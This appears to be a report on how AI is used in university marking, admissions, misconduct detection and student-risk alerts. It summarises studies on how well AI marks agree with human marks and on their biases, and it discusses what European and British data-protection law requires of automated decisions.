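In *AI Can Save Educators Time. Here's What It Shouldn't Take Away* (Campus Technology, 2026), Cristi Ford draws on research by the education nonprofit Digital Promise to argue that reviewing student work helps instructors spot misconceptions, understand students' experiences and adjust their teaching. If software takes over the review, instructors may learn less about their class even if the comments are as good as before.

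Participants in the Digital Promise study liked limited uses of AI, such as generating assessment questions that they could edit, and hoped that AI would handle administrative tasks so that they could spend more time on creative work and on students. These opinions do not measure how much instructors learn from reading. The article's keywords include an AI product from D2L, a company that sells teaching software, so there may be a commercial interest behind the article. The recommendation to ask whether saved time improves teaching is still useful, and it would make things harder for vendors.

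The loss depends on how the software divides the work. At Princeton, TAs read and graded each answer before seeing draft feedback, so they still learned what students had misunderstood. FeedbackWriter highlights the sentences relevant to each item. A tired TA might skip the rest of the essay as a result, but TAs reported that it also helped them notice errors they would have missed. When an AI tutor deals with students directly, staff have no reason to read anything the students write.

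In large courses, the instructor already depends on TAs for much of this knowledge. TAs who work from drafts can still pass it on, as long as the instructor keeps asking them.

Software can supply some of the missing information. A system that checks every essay against a marking guide could count how many students missed each point, which a person reading only a sample cannot do, but it would count only the mistakes that the guide anticipates. Tutor conversations are another source, and 16% of the instructors Li and colleagues interviewed reported using them to see where students were struggling. At Maryland, such records would have covered only about 15% of the students, and almost none of the requests were for feedback on students' own work. The records may also miss students who confidently misunderstand a topic, because those students may never ask about it.

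Instructors also learn less from reading homework than they used to. Duchi and colleagues argue that students can now get higher homework scores without learning more, because AI can do the work. Even a perfect solution may not show what the student understands. Their tutorials address this by having students work at the board. A student who has copied an answer will probably get stuck there, and a TA can see exactly which step went wrong.

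Where students still write under supervision, an instructor can keep most of the insight that comes from reading their work by reading a random sample before seeing any AI summary. If 10% of a large class share a misconception, a sample of 30 scripts has about a 96% chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.9³⁰). One example may look like an isolated slip, but the instructor can ask the software or the TAs how many students made the same mistake.

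## Marking student work

Marking involves applying a marking scheme (the instructor's list of what earns points) and exercising academic judgement. Academic judgement is a qualified academic's assessment of how good a piece of work is, and courts and complaints bodies usually do not replace it with their own. The balance between the two depends on the task.

The instructor chooses the right answer to a multiple-choice question before the exam, so marking means comparing the student's answer with the key. It requires judgement only if the question turns out to have two defensible answers.

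A partly correct proof needs more judgement. Suppose students must prove, for four marks, that the sum of two odd numbers is even. One student writes both numbers as 2*k* + 1, adds them to get 4*k* + 2 and correctly notes that this is even. But using the same *k* twice proves the claim only when the two numbers are equal. The scheme might take off one mark for a minor error and three for a major one. The marker has to decide whether this was a slip of notation or a failure to understand what a general proof requires.

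The marking scheme for an original essay may list only broad qualities such as "critical evaluation". If a psychology student argues that a famous memory experiment really measured obedience, that argument won't be on any list of points, and the marker has to decide whether it is any good.

*AI's Effect on Grading, Assessment, and Course Evaluation* (Hall, 2026) cites a November 2025 survey of 1,057 US faculty members, in which only 11% used AI to grade at some level.

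### A test on 761 psychology essays

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, tested AI on the kind of work that depends most on judgement. The Cambridge project collected 761 psychology essays that 125 volunteers at three British universities had written for real assessments between 2022 and 2025. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the essays. The team tried 27 prompts on each model, from a bare instruction to a full marking scheme with information about the usual spread of marks. It kept the prompts that worked best on a fifth of the essays, then combined the models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

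British universities mark out of 100 and group marks into bands. A First starts at 70, an Upper Second at 60, a Lower Second at 50 and a Third at 40, and marks below 40 are fails. The table compares the combined AI mark with the official human mark.

| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average gap in marks | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
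| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

Weighted kappa compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement that randomly shuffling the AI's marks among the essays would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than shuffling. The calculation squares each gap, so a ten-mark gap counts four times as much as a five-mark gap. Cambridge's 0.61 means the squared disagreement was 39% of the level expected from shuffling, compared with 67% at Manchester Metropolitan.

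Human markers also disagree, often for legitimate reasons. According to OpRaise, agreement between the AI and the official marks at Cambridge was close to what would be expected between two people, but it was lower at the other universities. Band agreement is a strict measure because, with bands ten marks wide, two markers who differ by five marks will place an essay in different bands about half the time. The project compared the AI with a single official mark for each essay, so its figures cannot separate the AI's errors from ordinary disagreement between academics.

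Models stronger than these three have since appeared, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and they may do better. The differences between universities are likely to persist as models change. A university that had seen only the Cambridge result would have badly overestimated how well the same system would do in Manchester.

### Middling marks and polished prose

All three models bunched their marks towards the middle. On average, every model marked an essay with a human mark of 75 several points lower and an essay with a human mark of 50 several points higher. The AI and human marks matched on average for essays with human marks between the upper 50s and the low 60s. The spread of the AI marks was 0.47 to 0.82 times that of the human marks, depending on the model and university.

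Some of this would happen with any second marker. Some essays given a 75 had a generous marker, so another lecturer would also tend to mark them lower. But a second lecturer would normally use about as wide a range of marks as the first, so this cannot easily explain a spread half as wide. OpRaise gave the models the usual distribution of marks and told them to avoid the middle, but the problem remained.

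Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) describes the same pattern in 50 bioscience essays that researchers gave to two versions of ChatGPT. The AI gave weak essays higher marks than human markers did and strong essays lower ones, and in one case the two marks were 40 apart. The AI's average was higher than the human average in all but one comparison. This may not hold elsewhere, because a marker that pulls every mark towards 60 will raise the average of a class that would otherwise get 55 and lower the average of one that would get 68.

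The models in the OpRaise study also gave higher marks to essays that were longer, had more complex sentences or used a wider vocabulary. These correlations were mostly small, but the same features had almost no relationship with the human marks. Better students might write longer essays, so these correlations cannot show that style caused the higher marks.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether writing style affects marks. They wrote 60 answers and rewrote each with grammatical errors, in informal language and in non-native phrasing, keeping the content the same. Two older open models marked every version out of 10, with instructions to ignore style. On essays, informal language lowered marks by 1.9 points with one model and 1.2 with the other, and non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.9. Most of the differences in mathematics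 and programming were too small to be statistically significant. An essay's content is harder to keep constant than a calculation's, since a casual rewrite can blur an argument. Even so, a university should not assume that telling a model to ignore a student's English will work.

Having several models mark the same work does not solve these problems. The three models in the OpRaise study agreed with one another more closely than with the human markers, though all three chose the same band for only 56% of essays. They were also consistent over time. When the team had them re-mark 100 essays over five days, Gemini and Claude gave identical marks at least 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 84% of the time. The project's follow-up paper, *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), concludes that the models shared their errors instead of cancelling them out.

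### The social contract

OpRaise also ran nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students. Participants described what the researchers call a "social contract" between students and academics, in which each expects respect, fairness and support from the other. Students put effort into an essay and expect someone who matters to them to read it. A comment in the margin or an argument about a mark can start a useful conversation. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work.

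This objection would remain even if the marks were accurate. When the researchers shortened AI feedback to the length of human feedback, participants struggled to tell the two apart. It mattered to many of them that a person had read the work. They also tolerated, and sometimes welcomed, differences between human markers, but were less willing to accept variation from AI.

Trust between staff, students and universities was already low. Some staff suspected that universities would use AI to cut jobs. Some participants thought people might have more confidence in "a specialised marking tool" than in "AI marking". Specialising the tool could improve it, but just renaming it would not. Students who later found out it was AI might trust the university even less.

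ai@cam, the Cambridge programme that funded the project, writes in its summary that "many" students would feel cheated. With 11 students, all discussing psychology, the groups are better evidence of why people object than of how many do.

### Exams with answers that people can check

AI marks better when the marking scheme leaves less to the marker's judgement. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested AI marking on a practical computer vision exam marked out of 35. Two people had independently marked each of the 570 students' scripts, and their marks differed by 2.61 on average. Marks from a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash differed from the average of the two human marks by 1.64.

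That comparison favours the AI, because averaging two people's marks removes some of their individual quirks. The team therefore also calculated, for each student,

*d* = ½(|*A* − *G*₁| + |*A* − *G*₂|) − |*G*₁ − *G*₂|,

where *A* is the AI's mark and *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the human marks. A negative average means that the AI disagreed with the two people less than they disagreed with each other. Gemini 3 Flash averaged −0.54. GPT-5.5 was about level with a human marker, and Claude Opus 5 was worse than one. On a second exam, in machine learning, with 1,038 students, the best models again beat the human benchmark.

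Gemini 3 Flash was also among the models that did poorly on the psychology essays, so the type of work seems to matter a great deal. The programming exam came with a reference solution and a breakdown of points, but an original essay has no reference solution. The same results show that a newer model is not always a better marker, since Claude Opus 5 is more recent than Gemini 3 Flash.

An AI can mark a question inaccurately even when it has a definite answer, if the AI has trouble reading the script. In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini marked scanned scripts from 296 students at ETH Zurich. Its mark exactly matched the teaching assistant's on 74% of short-answer parts but on only 33% of graph-drawing parts. It marked 31% of the multiple-choice parts incorrectly. In one case it misread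 the position of a cross, and in another it gave a negative total although the scheme set a minimum of zero. An online quiz with a fixed answer key would avoid both errors, so there is little reason to use a language model for multiple-choice items.

Across the chemistry exam, the AI gave too few marks on 24% of parts and too many on 14%. It once mistook the arrow on a diagram's axis for an electron and gave a correct answer no marks. It also gave full marks to an equation with unbalanced charges. Teaching assistants were more lenient than the AI with students who made an early arithmetic mistake and then used the right method. This leniency is hard to write into a marking scheme for every possible mistake. Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the totals, but the same student's score could differ by up to about 5 points out of 60 between runs, which might be enough to change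 a grade.

The AI was also too harsh on proofs. In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and the older o3-mini model each marked 30 answers to a five-part proof question. The two assistants chose the same level of solution quality 87% of the time, while the AI matched one of them 67% of the time and the other 63%. On the last part, which depended on the earlier ones, the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time and with the AI only 33%. The AI often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than they did. It also took marks off for leaving out steps that the course allowed students to skip, and for using methods that differed from the instructor's solution.

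An instructor could write some of these conventions into the prompt. A note that "students may use results from lectures without proof" would cover many of the skipped steps, but it would not settle whether using the same *k* twice is a minor or a major error.

### How instructions and earlier scripts change marks

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested six models on marking 28 scripts from a discrete mathematics exam. With a strict prompt, the models were often too harsh. When they were prompted to mark more generously, giving credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation, every model's average error decreased. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the exam total fell from 12.7 marks to 8.0. That is still large, because the best and worst students were only about 30 marks apart, judging by the figures.

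The generous prompt also made Gemini 3.1 Pro worse at ranking students. The correlation between its totals and the human markers' totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. A university that sets grade boundaries after seeing the results might do better to use the harsher prompt and adjust all the marks. With only 28 scripts, though, one or two students could account for much of the change. Sapkota and Murshed added the generous prompt after noticing harsh marking on this exam, so they would need to test it on another exam to show that it works in general.

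Habibullah and colleagues added a few sentences to the prompt telling the AI to mark harshly, including "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." In the computer vision exam, this made 14 of the 17 open models, which anyone can download and run, unusable, and three of these gave almost every student zero. The commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic became stricter but kept working. In the machine learning exam, the same instructions improved seven of the open models because they had been too generous before. An instructor who found that the instructions helped in one course could therefore make the marking much worse by reusing them in another.

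Training models on local marks worked better. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open models on about 3,900 marked answers from the two exams. After training, all five did at least as well as a human marker on both exams, on scripts from students whose work was not in the training data. Harsh instructions now changed their average error by at most 0.32 marks. A department with a few years of double-marked scripts could try this. However, both exams came from one university and involved code, so the method might not work as well on essays.

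The scripts a model has already marked can also affect how it marks the next one. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Grok 4.1 Fast marked 50 graduate reading reports both separately and in one long conversation that included the earlier reports and grades. The grades shifted significantly in the long conversation, and the students' ranking changed more than when the model marked the reports separately a second time. A student's rank could therefore depend on which reports were marked before theirs.

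Zhou and colleagues recommend starting a new session for each batch of work, although their results support using a new session for each report. However, a model that marks each report in a separate session cannot detect when it has given similar answers different marks. Sapkota and Murshed propose a separate check that compares answers across students after marking and sends inconsistencies to the instructor. They have not tested this check, but it could be combined with marking each script alone.

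### Three roles, and the evidence each needs

OpRaise sets out three ways to use AI in marking. The last column lists the evidence a university would need to collect on its own students' work.

| Role | What the AI does | What the university needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| Check on human marks | Marks each script separately, with a large gap leading to a human review | Reviews find more marking mistakes than re-marking scripts at random |
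| Marking assistant | Sorts scripts by likely quality or difficulty, or expands a marker's brief comments | Staff save time or give better feedback without adopting the AI's errors |
| Primary marker | Marks everything, with people reviewing some of it | The AI agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, including at grade boundaries |

The AI's mistakes do the least harm when it is used to check human marks, because they lead only to unnecessary reviews. But a fixed threshold would select the wrong essays for review. If the AI usually gives 68 to essays that people mark at 75, reviewing every essay with a gap of more than five marks would catch most of the best ones, whether or not their marks were right. The university should first measure the usual gap at each mark level, then review the essays that depart from it.

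It can then compare the results with random checks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scripts have seriously wrong marks. Re-marking 100 scripts at random would find about five of them, so re-marking the 100 that the AI picks out should find many more. The second marker should see neither the original mark nor the AI's.

The main danger of a marking assistant is that people adopt its marks. Jason Gulya, an English professor at Berkeley College, told Hall that once he has seen an 89, "I can't unsee it". A later section covers an experiment on whether teachers notice wrong AI marks. A department could run its own test with old scripts, showing some markers the AI's real suggestion and others a suggestion five points higher. If the second group gives higher marks, the suggestions are influencing them. An assistant that only drafts comments, like FeedbackWriter, suggests no mark but can still influence what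 the marker notices.

If the assistant sorts scripts into easy and difficult, staff also need to mark a random sample of those it labels easy, just as they would read a sample of the enquiries an agent handled alone.

Using an AI as the primary marker requires much stronger evidence. At least two people should mark a set of local scripts independently, without seeing the AI's marks, so that the university knows how much its own staff disagree. The set has to be large, because with 133 essays, as at Cambridge, a band agreement of 63% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. With 400 essays, the margin would be about five points. The true margins are wider if the same students wrote several of the essays. Few essays fall near the boundary between a pass and a fail, so the university would need to collect extra essays near it.

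The university should also check whether the AI makes larger errors for particular groups of students, and repeat Jadhav and colleagues' test by rewriting some of its own students' essays in non-native phrasing. Data-protection law adds requirements, which the next section covers.

The project's follow-up paper calls for new evidence whenever the underlying model changes, and the same should apply to a new prompt or type of assignment. OpRaise warns that a university may find it hard to go back to human marking once it has moved the staff and money elsewhere. The university could also lose the human marks it needs for testing the next model. Having people independently mark a random share of the work in every course would help with both problems.

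Participants in the study did not support AI as the only marker, and the project's advisory board wanted people to have final authority over marks whatever role the AI had. The essay results make it hard to justify using AI as the primary marker, even with human review, for work that counts towards a degree. The programming results support this use much more strongly, provided the university has tested the exact model and prompt on its own exam.

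### An oral exam that AI conducts and marks

At New York University's Stern School of Business, AI has both conducted and marked a final exam. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes the system, which questions each student aloud about their project and a case study. Ipeirotis and Rizakos built it after noticing that students in their course on AI products were submitting good written work that many could not explain in class. The system examined 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 the following spring.

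Three models then marked each transcript out of 20. They first marked separately, then revised their marks after reading one another's marks and reasons. One of them then produced the final mark. In the autumn, the separate marks were far apart, with Gemini averaging 16.3 and Claude 13.0. After the models revised their marks, the share of criteria on which all three gave the same score rose from 29% to 74% in the autumn and from 49% to 86% in the spring.

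A person reviewed an exam if the marks from Claude and GPT-5 still differed by more than one point, or if Gemini's mark was more than two points from the midpoint of those two. In the spring, this rule applied to one student in 37.

Under OpRaise's classification, the AI here is a primary marker, but there is little evidence that its marks are right. Ipeirotis and Rizakos state that agreement among models does not show that the marks are right. The review rule depends on disagreement, so it misses any error that all three models share, and the psychology study found that models do share errors. Letting the models read one another's marks first removes some of the disagreement that might have revealed a problem.

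The instructor and a teaching assistant also marked all 36 autumn exams. The instructor initially gave higher marks than the stricter models but accepted most of their marks after reading their evidence. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the instructor may have been lenient because of gaps in the teaching. They may be right, but the instructor's later agreement is not an independent check on the models, because it came after reading their detailed case for lower marks. Only two students asked for a re-mark, and neither gained points. This is also weak evidence that the marks were accurate, because students rarely complain about marks that are too high.

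This case is harder than marking an essay because the AI also controlled the questions. A second marker can correct an unfair mark, but cannot recover the answer that a student would have given to a clearer question. In the autumn, the AI asked several questions at once in 31% of the turns in which it asked any. Ordinary software that checked each turn reduced this to 11% in the spring. The AI also failed to choose cases at random, giving six of the first seven students the same one, so the team moved that choice into code as well. The AI interrupted students who had paused to think, and raising the time limit for silence from 5 to 15 seconds did not stop this.

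Students had mixed views of the exam. In the autumn, 70% of those who answered a survey said it tested their understanding, but 83% found it more stressful than a written one. In the spring, these figures were 66% and 63%. The share who considered the AI a fair evaluator rose from 33% to 56%. Some students with anxiety found the exam easier than a usual one, while an international student struggled to express ideas in English under pressure. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the exam needs a text alternative before it is used more widely, but they have not built one.

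They argue that the realistic alternative in a large course is no oral exam at all. That is a good reason to let AI conduct the exam, but a weaker one to let it mark the exam. The interviews would take an examiner about 19 hours for 37 students and hundreds for 1,000. NYU Stern keeps the transcripts and, for spoken exams, the audio, so an instructor with 37 students could mark every transcript before looking at the AI's marks. With 1,000 students, staff could do the same for a random 100, plus the roughly 30 that the review rule would pick out. If all three models shared a serious error on 5% of the exams, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one of those exams, and the instructor could then look for the same error in the rest.

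## Admissions, misconduct cases and risk alerts

Universities that use AI in consequential decisions usually call its output a recommendation. That is accurate only if a person considers the case and could reach a different answer, rather than just confirming the output as the decision.

Whether a person judges a case independently or just accepts the AI's output depends on what they see, what they can change and what they actually change in practice. An admissions officer who scores an essay before seeing the AI's score forms an independent view of it. A misconduct panel may have full authority to reject an accusation but have too little time, or only the software's report to go on.

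If staff overrule the software in only 1% of cases, the software may be excellent or the staff may not be checking its output. An office can find out by having staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing that output. If they differ from the AI in 10% of the sample, seeing the output removes nine in ten of their disagreements, so the AI is settling most of the cases that staff alone would have decided differently. Some of those changes will be corrections of human mistakes, so someone also needs to check who was right.

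### Virginia Tech's second reader

Virginia Tech received a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, for about 7,000 places. Applicants submit four short essays. Two people used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Virginia Tech (2025) announced that an AI model would replace one of the two readers. A second person now reads the essay if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) state that the AI only confirms the human's score and that staff make every admission decision.

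The AI's score is only a recommendation in this design, provided that readers score each essay before they see the AI's score. The AI cannot reject anyone, and a disagreement brings in another person. The weak point, as in NYU Stern's oral exam, is an error that the human reader and the AI share. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) found that AI scores differed from human scores for students still learning English, though the differences were subtler than with older scoring software. Two human readers could also both underrate such an essay, but the AI applies the same flawed scoring to every essay.

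The lower threshold of two points could trigger either more or fewer extra readings than the old rule. If the model's scores bunch towards the middle, as the AI marks for psychology essays did, they may differ less from a human reader's scores than another person's would. Virginia Tech's announcements describe rigorous testing for accuracy and fairness but give no figures. The most useful figures would be how often a second person reads an essay and how often that changes the score.

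Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrolment, estimated the time saved at 8,000 hours or more in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout* (Gecker, 2025). Reading about 230,000 essays once, at two minutes each, takes roughly 7,700 hours, so his estimate is about right before counting the extra readings.

An AI can also influence admissions without scoring applicants. Gecker reports that Stony Brook University has tested using AI to summarise essays and recommendation letters and point out things an officer should consider, such as an illness or a parent's death. An officer who reads only the summary cannot take an illness into account if the summary leaves it out.

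### GRADE at the University of Texas

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a model to decide how closely to read each PhD application. The model learned from 1,467 earlier applications to predict whether the admissions committee would admit an applicant (*GRADE*, Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013). It turned the prediction into a score out of 5, which reviewers saw along with the applicant's apparent strengths and weaknesses.

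In 2013 the GRADE model sorted 588 applicants into 27 likely admissions, 148 possible ones and 413 likely rejections. Only the middle group required a full review, which took about 20 minutes. For everyone else, a committee member checked the model's score in about a fifth of that time, looking for things the model could not use, such as publications and awards. If the reviewer agreed with the score, it stood. About six in ten applications (362) received only this check. The developers estimated that reviewing took 145 hours instead of 549.

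| | Virginia Tech | GRADE |
|---|---|---|
| What the model scores | Each short essay | Most of the application |
| What the person sees | The essay, without identifying details | The model's score and the file |
| If the two agree | The human's score stands | The model's score stands |
| What leads to more reading | A gap of more than two points | A middling score or a reviewer's objection |

Reviewers could overrule GRADE, but agreeing with it took about four minutes, while disagreeing required a full review. Some reviewers carried out 150 extra reviews against the chair's instructions. Waters and Miikkulainen call these reviews unnecessary because the outcomes did not change.

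The university's Graduate School told Texas Standard that GRADE never made admission decisions, because at least one faculty member evaluated each applicant at every stage. This is a fair description of the middle group, but for most of the likely rejections, the model's score nearly decided the outcome. Steve Rolston, who chaired the University of Maryland's physics department, told Inside Higher Ed that a reader who knows the algorithm's verdict will inevitably see the file differently. A later section covers the evidence on this.

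GRADE predicted 87.1% of the 2013 decisions correctly, but predicting rejection for every applicant would have been correct 84.4% of the time. The committee had seen GRADE's scores before deciding, so even this small advantage is not independent evidence of accuracy. The model was better at finding weak applications. It could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no false rejections, though "false" means only that the committee disagreed.

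The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020. The Graduate School said this was because the system was difficult to maintain, whereas the department, in a tweet quoted by the AI Incident Database, cited the potential to build bias into such systems.

### The case for automation

People also make inconsistent admission decisions. In the GRADE study, two reviewers' scores were within 0.2 points of each other 50.3% of the time, while GRADE and a reviewer were that close 40% of the time. An applicant's chances therefore depended partly on who reviewed the application. Espinoza defends the Virginia Tech model by arguing that people get tired and have bad days, while an AI is consistent.

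A uniform procedure is also easier to audit. GRADE used 58 of the 427 available features, and its developers could list the most important ones. The department could have replaced the college name on a thousand old applications and measured how much the scores changed. This test would not work on a committee member, who would soon notice the repetition.

However, the department seems not to have audited GRADE in this way. Manish Raghavan, who studied bias in algorithms at Cornell, told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that nobody appeared to have compared scores across demographic groups. The developers had included gender, ethnicity and national origin as possible inputs, and the model gave all three zero weight. They took this as evidence that admissions depended on merit. Critics replied that other features, such as attendance at a women's college or a historically Black university, could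 carry the same information. They are right that zero weight does not rule this out.

Consistency is also harmful when the model is wrong. Virginia Tech has about 200 human readers, whose biases differ and partly cancel out across the applicant pool, while a single model applies the same bias to all 57,622 applicants. Automation can be fairer than a committee, but only if someone tests it and can change or withdraw it.

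### AI detection at Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU, 2024) sensibly told staff in writing that the AI indicator in Turnitin, a program that checks student work for plagiarism, could not be the sole evidence for an allegation. The university's integrity team would dismiss any case without further signs of AI use.

However, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, cited emails and documents indicating that in practice ACU regularly relied on the detector's report alone. One paramedic student, whose essay the tool had marked as 84% AI-written, asked for the other evidence and received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, told the ABC that the university immediately dismissed cases with no evidence beyond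 Turnitin.

The internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. ACU called these figures "substantially overstated". They also include all accusations, not only wrongful ones. According to Broadley, the university dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. Staff therefore changed some outcomes, but the dismissal rate does not show how many of the remaining students were innocent.

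A detector that is right about most essays can still produce many false accusations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and a detector catches 80 of them but also flags 2% of the honest ones. It flags 98 essays, of which 18 are honest. If only 20 of the 1,000 are AI-written, it flags 16 of those and about 20 honest ones, so more than half of the accused students did nothing wrong. The error rate for honest essays is not enough to work out the chance that a flagged student cheated.

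Requiring more evidence helps only if that evidence is independent of the detector. ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* lists further signs, including fabricated references, very short editing times and a lack of typing errors. Anyone can check whether a reference exists. But careful students also make few typing errors, and a lecturer who has just seen a detector score of 84% may find an essay without them suspicious.

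An accusation can also harm a student before anyone decides the case. A nursing student called Madeleine waited six months for ACU to clear her, with "results withheld" on her transcript while she applied for graduate jobs. She believes this was part of the reason she did not get one. ACU also asked students for notes and internet search histories, a practice it says it has ended. Referring a student can therefore have serious consequences, and the person who does it needs to look at the evidence first.

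A professor at Adelphi University in New York accused a student, Orion Newby, of using AI, relying partly on detection software. It was unclear who was supposed to review the evidence. According to the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, the professor later wrote an email suggesting that he expected the integrity office to evaluate the case independently. The court found that Adelphi had not properly addressed detection results in the student's favour. Newsday reports that in January 2026 the judge ordered the university to expunge Newby's record, calling its finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". If the professor and the office each rely on the other's judgement, a case can end up being decided on the software's result alone.

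Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes a similar case, in which an autistic student got a zero after a panel found that the student had used AI. Britain's student complaints body ruled that the university had not properly considered the student's evidence, including essay plans. The university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

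ACU (2025) switched off Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025, initially as a pilot, and Curtin University's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) announced that Curtin would do the same from January 2026. The University of Melbourne has kept the detector and says that high scores do not automatically lead to allegations. Melbourne's position is defensible if staff investigate before accusing anyone, but ACU's experience shows that a written rule does not ensure that they will.

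### Who gets flagged

Many universities use models that flag students likely to fail or leave, so that an adviser can offer help. An unnecessary offer of help usually does less damage than a false accusation, but these models can still treat groups differently. For *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model on national US data to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree. Among students who did earn one, the models wrongly predicted failure for 19% of Black and 21% of Latino students, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, compared with 12% of white and 6% of Asian students, according to Education Week (2024). None of the technical corrections the researchers tried removed the gap.

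The effect of such an error depends on how the university uses the prediction. It could lead the university to reject a capable applicant, or to offer a student extra support through advising.

Risk models can also fail to direct help to students who need it. In *Are algorithms biased in education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2025) studied models that predict course and degree completion at community colleges. If colleges used these models to allocate support, at-risk Black students could get less help than white students at lower risk. They trace part of the problem to college records, which predict success less accurately for Black students, especially new ones. Collecting better data may help more than adjusting the model.

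Advisers decide how to respond to an alert, but they see only the students the model flags. In effect, its output determines that nobody will call the rest. At the University of East Anglia, students got an email if they attended less than 60% of classes in the first five weeks. A member of staff wanted a higher threshold but noted that it would mean more work for advisers, so the cut-off reflected staff time as well as students' need for help.

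### Did the alerts lead to help that worked?

Early evidence for risk alerts was weaker than it looked. Purdue University reported better retention from Course Signals, a system it piloted in 2007 that showed students a red, yellow or green light. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) recounts the main criticism, which is that students who stay longer take more courses and so are more likely to have taken several with Course Signals. Part of the apparent benefit came from comparing students who had stayed with students who had already left.

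Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, a randomised trial, followed 10,037 low-income or first-generation students at 11 US universities. Half were assigned advisers who used alerts and helped students plan their degrees. Most of these advisers had no more than 150 students each. After six years, 70% of each group had graduated.

Georgia State University was the exception. Its graduation rate was seven percentage points higher with the extra advising, and 15 points higher among Black students. This could partly be luck, since the evaluation counted results with a p-value below 0.10 as significant, and about one in 11 universities would pass that threshold by chance. But Georgia State was also the only university to continue the advising for six years, and its students with the extra advising had better grades and more credits after four years.

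The advisers probably contributed much of any benefit. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of 5,269 meetings in the Georgia State trial. It estimates that two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information an algorithm would not have, such as money troubles or family circumstances. The test cannot prove that the advisers chose well, but the result is consistent with their notes. A university that bought the alert software without hiring advisers would spend less but miss their contribution.

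British trials of lighter contact have been disappointing. *Using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions* (2024) covers trials at two universities commissioned by TASO, a charity that evaluates university programmes. Adding a phone call to an email alert made no measurable difference to how much students engaged with their studies. TASO's *Improving student wellbeing using analytics* (2026) found no measurable effect in three more trials of emails and app notifications. At the University of East Anglia, one group received a short email and the other a long one, so that trial cannot show whether emailing helps at all. At Northumbria University, the main comparison included thousands of students who were not at risk, which could hide a small benefit for those who were.

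Northumbria's trial also raised doubts about who the alerts reach. The university used both a survey and a model based on attendance, logins and library use to identify students who might need wellbeing support. Of the 3,093 students that either method identified, only 261 (8%) appeared on both lists, so the choice of method largely determined who would get help.

*Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) cites a large randomised trial of students with a predicted 31–40% chance of completing, in which those who received motivational contact stayed at a significantly higher rate. Choosing students who are struggling but still likely to respond may work better than contacting everyone below a cutoff.

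### The law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An application rejected or a final mark awarded by AI alone would normally qualify. Exceptions cover decisions that the person has explicitly consented to, that are necessary for a contract or that a law authorises. Even then, the person can generally ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

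Under EU regulators' guidance, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if someone at the university just clicks "approve". The person reviewing it must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low SCHUFA score. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could face an agency that disclaimed the decision and a bank that was unable to explain the score.

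The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells admissions or risk scores to universities, if a low score nearly always leads to rejection. The case is simpler for a university that produces its own scores. It is responsible for the whole process, so the test is whether its staff had a meaningful part in the decision. An EU university using GRADE would have had trouble showing this for some of the 362 applications that received only a check.

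The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with more permissive rules. Universities can generally automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, so a medical withdrawal like Leila Haddad's would be harder to automate than a request to change seminar groups. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so whether a decision counts as solely automated depends on what the person involved does.

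### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act classes four educational uses as high-risk:

- deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions
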